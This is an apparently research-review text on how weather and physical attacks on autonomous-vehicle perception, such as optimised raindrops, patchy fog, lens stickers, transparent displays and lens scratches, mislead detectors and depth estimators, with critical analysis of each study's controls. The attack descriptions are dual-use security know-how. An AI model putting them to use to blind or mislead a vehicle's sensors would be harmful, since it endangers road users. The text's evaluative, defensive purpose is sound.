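| Nearby pedestrians found | 76 of 80 (95%) | 74 of 80 (93%) |
| Distant pedestrians found | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All pedestrians found | 90% | 82% |
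| Average with three other classes, each at 90% | 90% | 88% |

The average falls by just two points, but detection of distant pedestrians could fall much more. For example, a detector might find a distant pedestrian in 70% of frames in clear weather and 40% in fog. If frames are independent, as in the earlier tracker example, getting six detections in a row takes 25 frames on average in clear weather, or 0.8 seconds. In fog it takes about 400 frames, or more than 13 seconds, but the car reaches the pedestrian in 4.3 seconds. In practice, detection improves as the car gets closer, but by then it may be too late to stop.

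Fog is especially likely to cause this pattern because it reduces contrast most for distant objects, which are also the smallest in the image. Results from ACDC are consistent with this. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition to assign every pixel to a class, and scored the overlap between the predicted and true areas. The average score over 19 classes was higher in fog (68.7%) than at night (59.2%), but the score for people was lower in fog (53.5%) than at night (67.4%). Scores for riders and bicycles were also lowest in fog. The researchers suspect that distant people and bicycles are harder to segment in fog because they have low contrast and also cover very few pixels. To test this directly, a study would have to report recall separately for each range of distances.

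### False detections without an attacker

Bad weather can also make a detector report things that are not there. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, 15% of the cars that YOLO11m reported in clear weather were errors, compared with 24% in rain and 31% at night. The share for people changed little and was about a quarter in most conditions.

A larger share of errors does not necessarily mean more errors. The ACDC images contain fewer cars than the American ones, so there are fewer correct reports, and the same number of errors makes up a larger share of the total. The paper's figures imply about 1.5 false cars per image in clear weather and 1.1 at night. Many of these are probably badly placed boxes around real cars, which also count as errors, rather than phantom obstacles on an empty road.

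Walz and colleagues estimate that it rains enough to produce spray about 100 times a year in North America and Europe, while dense fog occurs about 12 times. In their tests, a car trailing artificial spray overtook a test car and cut in front of it. The test car carried a camera behind the windscreen and two lidars on the roof, so the sensors could be compared in the same spray.

The camera's detector sometimes mistook the rear lights of the car in front for small, distant cars. These false detections seem less dangerous than they would be on an empty road, because a real vehicle was already there. Missed detections were the greater problem. With the spraying car parked 10 metres ahead and the wipers on, average precision fell from 100% in clear conditions to 71% by day and 29% at night. With the brake lights also on at night, it fell to 4% because the spray scattered their light. Without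 wipers, the detector almost never found the car.

Even when the detector found the car, the box was often the wrong size. By day, average precision fell from 71% to 15% when the evaluators required an overlap of 0.7 instead of 0.5. A system that judges distance partly from the size of the box could place the car too near or too far.

Lidar produced more persistent phantoms. Its laser pulses bounced off the droplets, and the detector classified clusters of these echoes as solid objects. The cloud of echoes was 13.5 metres long at 60 km/h and 22 metres at 100 km/h. In the 60 km/h test, when the spraying car was 16 to 24 metres ahead, the detector reported a false object in the spray 100% of the time. This lidar's whole housing spins, which throws off water. The other lidar had no such protection. Water blocked its view, so it produced far fewer phantoms but also stopped detecting the real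 car. The radar tracked the car throughout.

*SemanticSpray++* (2024), a dataset recorded on wet roads, shows the same division between lidar and cameras. Spray caused false detections in the lidar data, while wipers, blurred water and overexposed areas impaired the camera's detector. Adding a tracker improved the camera results substantially. Exhaust vapour and blowing snow also consist of small particles that reflect laser light, so they could plausibly cause similar false detections in lidar, but it would be wrong to assume the same of cameras.

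Reflections can create ghost objects in any weather. A lidar pulse that bounces off a glass wall can make a person in front of the glass also appear behind it. In tests in *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a detector marked 67.9% of such reflections as pedestrians with ordinary processing, and 1.3% after software removed the false points. Radar also produces ghost objects, because its waves are so long that many ordinary surfaces act as mirrors. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) describes these as a major potential source of false detections. For cameras, the closest equivalent is a light reflected in a wet road.

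### The US investigation of unexpected Tesla braking

A false detection can make a car brake for no visible reason. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into such braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, 2022). It had received 354 complaints in nine months (its closing document gives 314) and estimated that 416,000 vehicles were involved. Drivers reported sudden braking at motorway speeds while the driver-assistance system was on, sometimes repeatedly on one trip.

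NHTSA's closing document (NHTSA, 2026) is dated 29 June 2026, and the regulator made the decision public on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). By then the investigation covered 695,000 Tesla vehicles and 25,900 incidents. Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, and the driver overrode the braking with the accelerator. Drivers said they had seen no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking. NHTSA found no collisions or injuries.

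The document does not attribute the braking to bad weather. On the contrary, many complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. It doesn't say that shadows caused the braking either. It does report that some of the data matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from a combination of radar and cameras to cameras alone. That timing fits the idea that radar had been filtering out some of the cameras' mistakes, but NHTSA did not establish a cause. (A separate NHTSA investigation concerns Tesla crashes in poor visibility.)

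Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the unexpected braking. Reports later became rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. NHTSA closed it because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and required no action from Tesla, but said the closure did not rule out a safety defect.

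## Simulated weather chosen to mislead a model

Mahin and colleagues and Sakaridis and colleagues took the weather as it came and measured the average loss. Adversarial weather comes from a search for the weather that does the most harm. Researchers describe rain, fog or snow with adjustable numbers, such as the position of each drop on a lens or the density of the fog. A program draws this weather into a clear picture, runs the model on the result and adjusts the numbers to make the error larger. The two approaches measure different quantities:

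- Average loss = mean of L(x, w) over weather w drawn at random
- Worst-case loss = maximum of L(x, w) over every w in a set S

Here x is the clear picture, and w is the list of numbers that describes the weather. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the truth. S contains all the weather the researchers accept as plausible. The average loss depends on how often each kind of weather occurs, but the maximum is the loss under the most harmful pattern in S, however rare that pattern is.

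Suppose 3% of random drop patterns hide the pedestrian in the running example. A test with random drops then gives 97% recall. But an attacker who tries patterns at random and can see the detector's output has a 53% chance of finding a harmful one within 25 tries, and a 95% chance within 100. A white-box attacker needs fewer tries.

If only a few numbers describe the weather, researchers can test the whole range instead of searching it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) did this for stop signs in a driving simulator, with five detectors. One of them, YOLOv8, performed steadily worse as the simulator's fog density rose from 0 to 67%. The paper also maps pairs of conditions, such as fog density and the height of the sun. Testing the whole range shows where performance starts to fall and how far it falls, but it soon becomes impractical as the number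 of parameters grows. Six parameters with ten settings each make a million combinations, and the positions of 20 drops alone take 40 numbers to describe.

### Masks drawn without a search

In *fakeWeather*, one of the best-known papers on the subject, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) studied photographs taken through wet and snowy lenses and drew three fixed masks that imitate rain, snow and hail. They pasted the same masks onto 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and ran three image classifiers on the results. The attack involves no search, and the attacker needs to know only the size of the image.

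The paper gives success rates from 30% to 82.5%, but these count every misclassified image, including those that the network gets wrong without a mask. The clean error rates therefore belong beside them:

| Network | Wrong on clean images | Wrong with rain mask | Wrong with snow mask | Wrong with hail mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25% | 72% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 8% | 67% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
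| CapsNet | 20% | 36% | 30% | 63% |

The snow mask added about 72 percentage points to ResNet-32's error rate but only 10 to CapsNet's. With 200 images, the margin of error on CapsNet's 30% error rate is about 6 points either way, so the 10-point increase is uncertain.

The masks are also very coarse, because each snowflake is one pixel and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. At the same scale, a flake in a picture 1,920 pixels wide would be 60 pixels across, four times the width of the pedestrian at 60 metres. The published recipe turns about 150 of the 1,024 pixels almost white, so large errors are unsurprising in networks trained on clean pictures.

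The same paper lists results for an earlier attack that uses a search to choose the position and colour of a few pixels. Changing five pixels this way misled LeNet-5 on 93% of images, ResNet-32 on 79% and CapsNet on 36%. The snow mask, which changes 150 pixels without a search, did about as much damage or less. However, errors may have been counted differently for the two attacks. A one-pixel version of the search attack scored 19% on CapsNet, slightly below the network's clean error rate, so the search results probably exclude images that the network already misclassified. If so, the comparison understates the advantage of searching.

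### Choosing where the drops go

In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) searched for the most harmful positions for drops on a lens. They began with Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. Within those parts, their program tries several random positions for a drop, keeps the one that lowers accuracy most, and then places the next drop in the same way. It simulates each drop by blurring and distorting a small disc of the image. Grad-CAM uses the network's internals, so this is a white-box attack. One pattern must work on all images of a class, such as parrots, because drops on a lens stay in place when the view changes.

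| Drops placed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of VGG-19 on ImageNet | 100% | 72% | 59% | 46% | 39% |
| Accuracy of ResNet-34 on Caltech-101 | 100% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 43% |

Both rows start at 100%, so the test apparently includes only images that the networks classify correctly without drops. That avoids the counting problem in *fakeWeather*.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes simply from the amount of water. The images are 224 pixels wide and high, and each drop has a radius of 10 pixels, so 40 drops can blur a quarter of the picture. In another test, 20 drops with a radius of 15 pixels, which can blur slightly more, lowered VGG-19's accuracy to 37%, almost the same result as with 40 small drops. Measuring how much the positions matter requires comparing chosen drops with random ones.

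Guesmi and colleagues compare three arrangements of simulated raindrops. Accuracy was 97% with random drops, 76% with positions the paper calls non-optimal, and 40% with the chosen positions. Each figure comes from a single arrangement, so the contrast the paper emphasises, between a 3% loss and a 60% loss, does not establish that choosing the positions makes rain 20 times as harmful. The 76% result also shows that drops can do considerable damage without being in the best places. A convincing test would draw several hundred random arrangements with the same number and size of drops, and count how many do as much harm as the chosen one.

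The paper's abstract reports losses of more than 45% and 40% with 20 drops, but the table above shows losses of 41 and 31 points. Only the larger drops caused losses above the abstract's figures. Accuracy also varied widely by class. With 10 drops, it was 43% for Walker hounds and 86% for parrots. ImageNet contains 120 dog breeds, and a little blur can make one look like another. Telling a pedestrian from a car is easier, so these losses probably overstate how much the same drops would affect a car's detector.

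The researchers intend the pattern for a translucent sticker on the lens, but they report results only from edited images, and real optics would probably weaken the effect. Each simulated drop spans 20 of the image's 224 pixels, or about 170 pixels in the example camera's picture. On that camera, even a real 1-millimetre drop, which makes a blur about 220 pixels wide, barely lowers a pedestrian's contrast. A smaller drop would make a narrower and even fainter blur.

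Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) aimed for more realistic drops in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that the first learns to make them realistic. They trained it on 1,119 pairs of photographs with and without real drops. They also included a classifier in the training, so that the generator learned to produce drops that mislead classifiers. The trained system, AdvRD, takes a clear picture and 64 random numbers and produces a picture with drops. The search for a misleading picture varies only those numbers.

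With access to the target's internals, AdvRD misled six classifiers on 84% to 91% of images. The black-box version generates up to 25 variants of each image and stops when one fools the target. It succeeded on 48% to 63% of images. Against three networks hardened by training on adversarial noise, it reached at least 52%, while the best noise attack reached 29%. This comparison favours AdvRD, because the researchers prepared the noise attacks on a different network, without querying the target.

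Five tries were enough to mislead ResNet-50 on 51.2% of images. If every image were equally vulnerable, each try would have about a 13% chance of success, and 25 tries would mislead the network on 97% of images. In a test of longer searches, 25 tries succeeded on only 63.4% of images, and 35 tries on 67.1%. Evidently almost any pattern of drops misleads the network on many images, while about a third of images withstand dozens of patterns.

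Liu and colleagues checked the realism of their generated raindrop pictures with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ statistically. The distance between generated and real pictures was 34.0, compared with 33.3 between two sets of real ones. These distances are close, but the sets show different scenes, which may account for much of both. The measure also compares whole collections, so it doesn't test whether water could form any particular pattern.

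### Rain and snow at equal density

Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, came close to comparing adversarial and ordinary falling rain at the same density. Their program starts with scattered bright dots and stretches them into streaks, as a camera's exposure does. Over 20 steps it adjusts the dots, the length and direction of the streaks, and their brightness, using the internals of a classifier called Inception v3. The researchers then compared the result with ordinary rendered rain whose streaks covered the same area, on 1,000 images:

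| Network | Wrong with ordinary rain | Wrong with chosen rain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (used in the search) | 45.5% | 98.6% | 53 points |
| Inception v4 | 43.2% | 54.3% | 11 points |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 41.6% | 50.1% | 9 points |
| Xception | 44.0% | 62.5% | 19 points |

These rates also include images that the networks misclassified even when clean, but they misclassified at most 4% of the clean images, so this makes little difference here.

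Rain chosen to mislead one network loses most of its advantage over ordinary rain when the target is a different network. For an attacker who does not know a car's software and cannot test patterns on it, ordinary rain would account for most of the damage. The remaining difference may come partly from brightness, because rain patterns that cover the same area can differ in brightness, and brighter streaks do more harm. When Zhai and colleagues raised the brightness limit in steps, the success rate on Inception v3 rose from 82.3% to 99.9%.

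The same paper has some of the most relevant results for driving, because it also tests its attack on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car. The simulated rain lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 74.6% to 5.6%, with a required overlap of 0.7. The same rain lowered four other versions of Faster R-CNN from between 72% and 78% to between 12% and 18%. These losses are far greater than those Mahin and colleagues measured in real rain. But the paper compares the attack only with clean images and noise attacks, so the figures do not separate the effect of searching for harmful rain from the effect of rain itself. The attack may also have transferred unusually well because all five detectors share the same basic design.

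A pattern of streaks chosen for a single picture may not fit the next frame. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn therefore placed their weather in a three-dimensional scene, so that snowflakes disappear behind objects, look larger near the camera and fall consistently from one frame to the next. They attacked models that estimate optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between two frames and can help a vehicle detect moving objects. Their search for misleading weather could shift each of 3,000 particles slightly and change its colour and transparency.

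In scenes from an animated film, random particles changed the motion estimated by a network called GMA by 3.77 pixels on average, while particles chosen to mislead it changed the estimate by 9.50 pixels. Across six networks, the chosen particles had 1.4 to 2.5 times the effect of the random ones. They were chosen to make the networks estimate no motion, and in some examples this largely worked, even though both the camera and the particles were moving.

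The measure's weakness is that it records any change from the clear-weather estimate, including changes that occur because a network correctly detects a falling snowflake. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that the more accurate networks picked out the motion of single particles, while the less accurate ones spread it over larger areas.

Their results also show that such searches do not always find the worst case. For three of the six networks, changing only colour and transparency did more damage than changing positions as well. A perfect search that could also change positions would do at least as much damage, because it could leave them alone. The reported damage is therefore a minimum for what the allowed weather could do, and a model that withstands a search may still fail in weather the search missed.

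In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. They tested four versions of CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches each of several written labels. Their method first mixes a fixed layer of rain into the picture. It then uses only the model's scores to search over the size, density and direction of the drops and over several patches of light. On 300 everyday photographs, the four versions' accuracy fell from 97% to 35%, 98% to 42%, 98% to 58% and 93% to 54%.

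Rain accounts for just part of the drop in accuracy. An earlier attack that changed only the lighting reduced accuracy on the same photographs to 46%, 64%, 84% and 51%. For the last model, lighting alone lowered accuracy slightly more than rain and lighting together. The rain can also be heavy, since the first step lets the rain layer make up as much as 70% of the mixed image, although a penalty discourages large changes.

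### How patchy the fog may be

The outcome of a fog attack depends almost entirely on how freely the search can vary the fog. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) searched over two quantities in Koschmieder's equation, the atmospheric light A and the extinction coefficient β. A separate network estimated the distance to every point in the picture. The researchers attacked four classifiers in two ways.

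With uniform fog, the search could adjust only two numbers, A and β, for the whole picture. The resulting fog misled the classifiers on 3% to 17% of images, depending on the network and dataset. When A and β could vary smoothly from place to place, the search had thousands of values to adjust and could lighten one part of the picture while darkening another. The success rate rose to between 96% and almost 100%. Patchy fog was also more effective against networks that were not used in the search, misleading them on 20% to 61% of images, compared with 2% to 15% for uniform fog.

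The search took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move A and β by at most about 0.1 from their starting values. That range excludes fog dense enough to hide everything, so the results don't show that uniform fog is harmless. Within that range, a model's response to uniform fog is a poor guide to its response to patchy fog.

It is much less clear whether nature could produce the harmful patches. Gao and colleagues smoothed the fog across the two-dimensional image rather than through three-dimensional space, so two objects side by side at the same distance could end up in noticeably different fog. A real fog bank also has to look right from the car's next position, but the method checks only one view.

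Patchy fog is more plausible in satellite images, where the camera looks down on cloud and mist. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated fog from Perlin noise, a standard way to draw natural-looking clouds in computer graphics, and adjusted it to produce a particular wrong label. The fog produced that label on 97.67% of images in one dataset and 99.93% in another. Fog prepared for one network misled others in up to 83.74% of cases. This may be because the pattern exploits a weakness the networks share, or because the fog is thick enough to hide the features they all use. A comparison with random fog of the same thickness would distinguish between these explanations.

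Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, made such a comparison for steering. They attacked two networks that predict the steering wheel's angle directly from a picture of the road. They trained one GAN to turn sunny road scenes into foggy ones, then trained another version with an extra reward for fog that moved the predicted angle away from its clear-weather value.

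Both versions of the fog changed the pictures by about the same amount, but the steering angles predicted in them differed by an average of 1.09 radians (62 degrees of the steering wheel) for one network and 0.76 radians (44 degrees) for the other. The type of fog therefore matters as well as its amount. These figures measure the difference between the two predictions, not how much more error the chosen fog caused. If ordinary fog turned the wheel 30 degrees too far left and chosen fog turned it 30 degrees too far right, the predictions would differ by 60 degrees even though both were equally wrong.

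Ten people compared the chosen fog with photographs of real fog, and on average 48% of them found it realistic enough. With so few judges, this is weak evidence for or against the fog's realism.

### If nobody can steer the rain

An obvious objection to this work is that nobody can control where raindrops fall, and the researchers mostly agree. Schmalfuss and colleagues write that manipulating real weather is "clearly impossible" and present their attack as a test under worst-case conditions. Zhai and colleagues describe their search as a way to find which natural rain would make a model fail, so that engineers can simulate it and prepare for it, rather than a way to control rain. They also photographed an artificial shower with the density and direction their search had found, and it fooled a detector. However, they show only example pictures, and they could not control the brightness of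 the streaks.

The reply holds only if the harmful weather is likely enough to occur. A search shows that a harmful pattern exists within the set S, but gives little information about how often it will occur. If a program chooses the most harmful of ten positions for each of 20 drops, random drops would match all 20 choices about once in 10²⁰ showers. Many other arrangements might be nearly as harmful, so the real risk could be far higher, but the search alone cannot show that.

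Random trials are more informative here because the number of tries needed gives an estimate of how rare the harmful pattern is. If one random pattern in 25 hides a pedestrian, drivers will meet such patterns regularly. AdvRD's black-box attack resembles such a trial, except that its generator had already learned to produce misleading drops. Liu and colleagues found some evidence with real water that misleading patterns can arise by chance. They sprayed drops randomly on a moving sheet of glass, and for more than half the images, the drops misled a classifier in at least one frame of a five-second video.

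A tracker can keep following a pedestrian through a single missed frame, and falling rain forms a new pattern in every frame. Even if random streaks hid the pedestrian in 45% of frames, independently each time, the chance of the 60 misses in a row needed to delete a track would be about 1 in 10²¹. The average loss is therefore usually the better guide to what a car will do in falling rain or snow.

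Drops on the lens stay in place, so the same ones can cause all 60 misses. If 3% of arrangements hide a pedestrian straight ahead, about one wet lens in 33 has one. An arrangement like those the search finds can then occur by chance, or a person can reproduce it by putting something on the lens.

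## Marks on lenses and signs that pass for weather or wear

A program can place a simulated drop anywhere in a picture and give it sharp edges. A person who marks a real lens has far less control, because the mark is badly out of focus.

### Why a mark near the lens becomes a blur

Like a small raindrop, a small mark on the cover blocks only part of the light that reaches each pixel. On the example camera, a 1-millimetre mark makes a blur about 220 pixels wide and removes at most 11% of the light. A mark half as wide makes a blur of about 195 pixels and removes at most 3%. Even a microscopic speck would spread over 166 pixels, 12 times the width of the pedestrian at 60 metres. Shrinking a mark makes its blur fainter but only slightly narrower, so small marks can't produce the pixel-by-pixel noise that many simulated attacks rely on.

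The blur also widens as the mark gets closer to the lens. If the 1-millimetre mark were 3 millimetres from the lens opening instead of 30, its blur would be wider than the picture, and the mark would only dim the view slightly. Eigen (2013), in *Restoring an Image*, describes the classic way of photographing through a dirty window by holding the camera right against the glass, so that the dirt blurs "to the point of invisibility".

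Dirt on a lens can add light to an image as well as remove it. *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2009) attributes the damage to both attenuation and scattering, and *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) also describes contaminants that scatter stray light towards the camera.

A mark on the lens lacks fine detail, but it affects every image the camera takes, and the attacker doesn't have to touch a sign or a pedestrian. The mark can't adapt to the scene, so a single coarse pattern has to work at many distances and angles.

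### Stickers, patches and a transparent display

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, were the first to demonstrate such an attack with a real camera. They printed coloured dots on transparent film and placed it over the lens. Their formula for each dot has the same form as the one for a raindrop on the lens, with the dot's colour in place of the light that comes through the drop. The dot's opacity α fades towards the edge:

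α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

Here α_max is the greatest opacity, d is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by its squared radius, and β sets how quickly the edge fades. The researchers photographed scenes with and without single dots to find the radius, opacity and softness that a real dot produces. They fixed those values and searched only over the dots' positions and colours. The attack was a white-box attack on ResNet-50, an image classifier.

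They then filmed five videos of 1,000 frames each through stickers with at most six dots. The classifier named the object correctly in 27% of frames and gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen in just over half. It called a stop sign a guitar pick in 605 of 1,000 frames. The paper gives no results for the same videos without a sticker, and the classifier mislabels 36% of clean street-sign test images anyway. But it called none of those clean signs a guitar pick, so that label is good evidence that the dots caused the error.

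The optical limits make the attack much less successful. In simulated tests on street signs, dots that a printer and lens could produce yielded the attacker's chosen label in 33% of images, averaged over 50 labels. Without those limits, the researchers reached 83% for one label, but the dots were too opaque and too bright to print.

A car's detector has to find several objects at once, and hiding everything would attract attention. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, therefore searched for a pattern that hides stop signs but leaves other objects visible. Their search lowered the scores for stop signs in YOLOv5, a detector, and penalised any change in the scores for other classes. They put the printed pattern on a webcam and filmed a computer screen showing driving videos:

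| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 42% | 22% |
| Random pattern with as many shapes | 21% | 19% |
| Plain red | 93% | 83% |
| Plain cyan | 99% | 82% |

The optimised pattern caused about twice as many missed stop signs as a random one, and barely affected the detection of other objects. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to respond.

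In a demonstration on a Tesla Model X, the same researchers covered the front camera with plain coloured film instead of the pattern. Red film prevented the car from detecting a stop sign, and cyan film made its display show a red traffic light as green. Plain films like these hid nearly everything in the webcam test, so the demonstration is closer to blocking the camera than to a selective attack.

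A printed film can't change when the car reaches a different sign. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, replaced the film with a small transparent display in front of the lens. Their system, EvilEye, needs a second source of information, such as GPS and a map of signs, to select a prepared pattern for the next sign. The pattern blurs because the display is so close to the camera. The researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 pairs of displayed and photographed patterns to predict how a displayed pattern would look when photographed, and used those predictions in their search for patterns.

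The researchers tested EvilEye on model signs about 3 centimetres wide, at distances equivalent to 12 metres or less for a real sign. In a room lit at 120 to 600 lux, it misled a sign classifier in every frame. At 3,000 lux, about as bright as noon on an overcast day, it did so in 89% of frames. Stop-sign detectors were harder to fool in bright light. The attack worked in direct sunlight only after the researchers put a dark filter in front of the display, which also dims the camera's view of the road. All tests used a fixed camera exposure, whereas a car's camera would normally adjust its exposure.

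### A scratch that turns headlights into streaks

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues at Clemson University, June 2026) describes SLASH, an attack that uses small scratches on the lens or its protective cover. Cameras also pick up scratches in ordinary use, whereas a film or a display is plainly a foreign object.

Unlike a dot, a scratch deflects some of the light from a bright, compact source mainly along one direction, which gives the source a streak in the image. The streak is concentrated in one place, whereas the stray light described in *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) lowers contrast across the whole view. The streak appears only when there is a suitable light source, and it moves with that source, so a streak from a car's headlights follows the car through the picture.

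The attack targets software that estimates distance from a single image. In one image, a small car nearby can look the same as a large one far away, so the network has to rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and where the tyres meet the road. A bright streak next to a car disturbs those cues.

He and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the parked car once and never returns. The attacker knows roughly what camera and type of model the car uses, and can run a similar model offline and see its output. The search for a harmful scratch then works in three steps:

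1. A geometric model treats each scratch as a straight line and calculates where its streak will fall. The streak's length equals the width of the blur that a single point on the cover would make.
2. A simple renderer adds the streak to the picture as extra light.
3. The search adjusts the angle and position of two scratches to make a chosen vehicle seem closer or farther away, averaged over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames.

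The attacker controls only four numbers, compared with thousands in the patchy-fog attack. The researchers tested the scratches in simulation on 892 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset that includes distances measured by lidar. They marked the bright spots on each target vehicle by hand, mostly headlights at night and reflections by day. The table gives the average error without a scratch, as a percentage of the true distance, followed by the change the scratches caused, in percentage points. A minus sign means the vehicle appeared closer.

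| Depth model | Light | Error without scratch | Change, random scratches | Change, optimised for closer | Change, optimised for farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | +10 | −3 | −20 | +14 |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −11 | −8 | −29 | +9 |
| md4all | Day | +7 | −1 | −16 | +12 |
| md4all | Night | +14 | −3 | −32 | +23 |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | 0 | −1 | −9 | +5 |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +3 | +6 | −9 | +36 |

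If a car is 20 metres away at night, md4all would on average place it at 22.8 metres without scratches. Scratches optimised for "farther" move the estimate to 27.4 metres, which could delay braking. Scratches optimised for "closer" move it to 16.3 metres. This is a large shift from 22.8 metres, but the error is only slightly larger than it was without scratches.

Random scratches are the right control, but the comparison probably understates their harm because the paper reports their mean effect, in which shifts towards and away from the camera cancel out. If half of all random scratches made a car appear 15% closer and half made it appear 15% farther away, the mean shift would be zero. The spread of the individual results would show how often an ordinary scratch does as much harm as a designed one.

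The results in the table are also favourable to the attacker, because the researchers optimised the scratches on the same sequences they used to measure the error. In another test, they optimised scratches on some scenes and applied them to new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles. Between 24% and 92% of the shift remained, depending on the model, the light and the direction. The largest placement error they simulated also reduced MonoDepth2's daytime "farther" shift from 14 points to 1.

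Software that both detects vehicles and estimates their distance was harder to mislead. Across three such detectors, the largest shifts were 8.5 points farther and 7.5 points closer, both at night. But when the researchers applied night-time scratches designed for the depth models, these detectors stopped detecting between 13% and 52% of the vehicles. An attacker who guesses the wrong model therefore can't control which error results, but can still cause a dangerous one.

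### The scratch outdoors

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other on a tripod beside a car park, so both recorded the same scene. One camera had a scratched cover and the other a clean one. They took the scratches from the nuScenes search and did not adjust them for the site.

When a white SUV was parked in front of the cameras, the scratch changed a detector's distance estimate by up to 11% during the day and 17% at night, but only at certain angles to the light. When the headlights pointed almost straight at the cameras at night, the detector missed the SUV in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6% of frames through the clean one. With high beams on, it missed the SUV in every frame through both covers, so glare could prevent detection even without the scratch.

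The SUV then drove towards the stationary cameras. The effect was strongest when the SUV was 15 to 30 metres away. In the clearest daytime case, md4all's distance estimate rose from about 20 metres to about 26. At night, the same model placed the SUV about 7 metres too close. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

Two controls support the explanation that the streak caused the error. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates differed by at most about 1.5% by day and 6% at night. With the scratched cover on and the SUV's lights off at night, the estimates shifted by an average of only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for the detector.

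Neither control used an ordinary scratch, so the outdoor tests provide less evidence that the design of the scratch mattered. They still provide some evidence, because in daylight one cover designed to make the vehicle seem closer and another designed to make it seem farther each moved the detector's distance estimate in the intended direction. The tests had no independent measurement of distance, so the clean camera's estimate served as the reference. Both cameras stood still, and there was only one target vehicle.

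The error also occurred with a stereo camera, which calculates distance from the difference between two views. When the researchers covered one of its two lenses with scratched glass, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away where the real surface was 21 metres away. A vehicle using this camera would detect an obstacle that was not there.

The results apply to cameras with an exposed lens or a cover close to it. He et al. have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where many driver-assistance cameras sit. In their model, increasing the distance between the scratch and the lens by about half shortens the streak by 35%, and the curve and coatings of a windscreen could change it further. The attack also fails when many lights produce streaks at once and hide the intended one. It is unknown how much the attack would affect a car that combines cameras with radar or lidar.

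The researchers tried several defences on md4all, and none of them stopped the attack:

- Two programs that remove lens flare reduced the night-time "farther" shift from 23.0 points to 21.5 and 19.6. One of them also erased real headlights. Processing time rose from 15 milliseconds per frame to about 50 for one program and 170 for the other. The example car travels 2.4 metres in 170 milliseconds.
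- Four general tools for brightening, denoising or sharpening contrast left between 15.9 and 22.6 points of the same shift. One of them made the "closer" attack worse.
- Training the model on images with random scratches barely helped once the attacker repeated the search against the retrained model. The night-time shifts were then 33.5 points closer and 20.2 farther, compared with 32.4 and 23.0 before.

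They conclude that a defence should check the condition of the optics and compare the camera's output with that of other sensors, but they leave its design to later work. Until then, replacing a scratched cover would remove the scratch even if no one suspects an attack.

### Snow and wear on signs

A mark on a sign stays in focus, so it can have much finer detail than a mark on a lens. Etim (2025), in *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, tested patches of snow, which a driver would hardly notice in winter. The study used five signs from Google Street View and nine pictures of snow made by image generators. For each of the 45 combinations, a program tried the snow in many positions on the sign to find the one that produced the most confident wrong label.

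It found a misleading position in 43 of the 45 cases. Both failures were on the yield sign, even though the classifier had been least confident about that sign when it was clean (68%, compared with 77% to 95% for the others). The classifier labeled the stop sign as a speed limit sign in six of its nine cases. With all nine patches, it labeled the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with more than 96% confidence, although it had been only 77% confident in the correct label for the clean sign. Since the shape of the snow made so little difference on the merge sign, the patches probably worked by hiding the part of the symbol that distinguishes the two signs.

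The 43 successes come from only five photographs, so they are weak evidence about signs in general. All the tests were run in software on a small classifier with three convolutional layers, and each snow position had to mislead it in only one view. The paper also has no test with snow in random positions. If randomly placed snow misled the classifier half the time, ordinary winter weather would be a bigger problem than deliberate attacks.

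Etim calls the attack black-box, but the search needs the classifier's confidence scores for every position it tries, and took between 12 and 96 minutes per combination. An attacker putting snow on a sign can't get those scores from a passing car and would have to use a substitute model, which the study doesn't test. Snow also melts and blows away, as the paper acknowledges.

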